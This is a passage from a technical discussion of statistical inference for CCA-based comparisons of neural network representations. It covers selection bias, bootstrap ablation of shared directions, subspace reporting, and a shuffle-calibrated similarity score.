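Shrinkage matters little for pair 1, where coefficients keep more than 99 percent of their size on average. For pair 4 they would keep only about half, so a true coefficient of 0.70 would come out near 0.35. The second step therefore removes the pairs whose coefficients would shrink most. It also discards pair 4, which is a real signal. Using more images would address this.

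### Choosing pairs before computing intervals

The procedure computes intervals only for pairs that have passed earlier tests on the same images. Ordinary intervals do not account for this selection, so their coverage can fall below the nominal level. Kessler and Levina chose their three directions in this way. They consider selection less of a problem within a direction, because they report all its intervals, but say that choosing directions by a test may need a separate adjustment. They point to methods for testing hypotheses arranged in a tree, with directions as branches and coefficients as leaves.

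Selection makes almost no difference for a pair as strong as the first one in the example, since that pair would pass in practically every sample. The risk is greatest for borderline results. A true coefficient of 0.04 passes the corrected test only when its estimate is high by chance, and the estimates that pass average about 0.05. Readers who see only the named neurons would therefore overestimate the weaker ones. Borderline pairs should have a similar problem.

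Some methods build the selection into the test. *Selecting the dimension of a subspace in principal component analysis* (Choi, 2016) proposes a test for how many dimensions to keep in PCA or CCA. The test controls the false positive rate exactly by conditioning on the selection. It tests whether a chosen subspace contains all the significant signals, but does not provide intervals for coefficients.

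With networks, the simplest solution is to choose the pairs and groups on one set of images, then fit CCA and compute the intervals on a new set. The second fit must estimate both sides again, because fixing one side from the first set would repeat the error of split-sample regression.

Researchers often select layers before running CCA, for example by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and examining only the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* accounts for this selection by applying the same shuffle to all the layers of one network and recording the highest score over all layer pairs for each shuffle. The observed maximum then has to exceed the shuffled maxima. The first step of the procedure could do the same, but it would have to repeat the layer search in every shuffle.

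### Ablation and projection without intervals

A successful intervention makes intervals unnecessary for one kind of claim: a claim about what removing a specific vector does to a specific network. If removing the vector damages the network's performance, the direction matters to that network, whatever its standard errors are. This holds however the vector was chosen, even if it was generated at random.

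An analyst who calls a direction "the direction the two networks share", or lists its most important neurons, is making a claim about that particular vector. Another sample of images might give a different vector whose removal does just as much damage. The projection experiments in *SVCCA* can't single out a vector either, since accuracy after projection depends only on the subspace.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which removing a component had no effect because other parts of the network compensated, and work in which altering a subspace activated a pathway the network did not normally use. It also cites evidence that some causal methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

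An analyst can combine the two approaches by removing each bootstrap version of the direction separately. If the effect on accuracy is nearly the same every time, the causal result is stable even when the coefficients are not. The spread of these effects also gives an interval for the effect on accuracy. For comparison, the analyst should also remove random directions whose variates account for as much of the layer's variance. Each replicate requires one evaluation of the network, so a few hundred replicates would be more practical than 10,000.

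### Reporting only subspaces or similarity scores

Given these difficulties, researchers could reasonably decide never to interpret individual directions. Most published claims about shared representations concern subspaces or overall similarity anyway.

For wide, similar layers, the data may support interpreting only a subspace, not individual directions. A hundred correlations evenly spaced between 0.95 and 1 lie about 0.0005 apart, and with 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.0006. Most of the canonical pairs would swap order with their neighbours, so the third step would merge them into one large group and the procedure would return a subspace.

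A single similarity score avoids the instability of directions, but chance still inflates it, especially in wide layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this with the same kind of shuffling as the first step. If $s$ is the observed score and $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the scores from shuffled data, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

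In the example, the mean canonical correlation is 0.42 and $\tau$ is about 0.13, so the calibrated score is 0.33.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. The paper compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, where some layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. Before calibration, models appeared to become more alike as they got larger. After calibration, this trend disappeared for SVCCA. For another global measure, linear centred kernel alignment, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For measures of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the same calibration to all its alignment measures.

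A calibrated score is better for measuring how similar two networks are, and a subspace is better for determining what a later layer or classifier can use. A researcher can't use either to decide which neurons to examine next. For that, the one separate pair in the example is more informative than the score of 0.33, which would be the same whichever four neurons were responsible.
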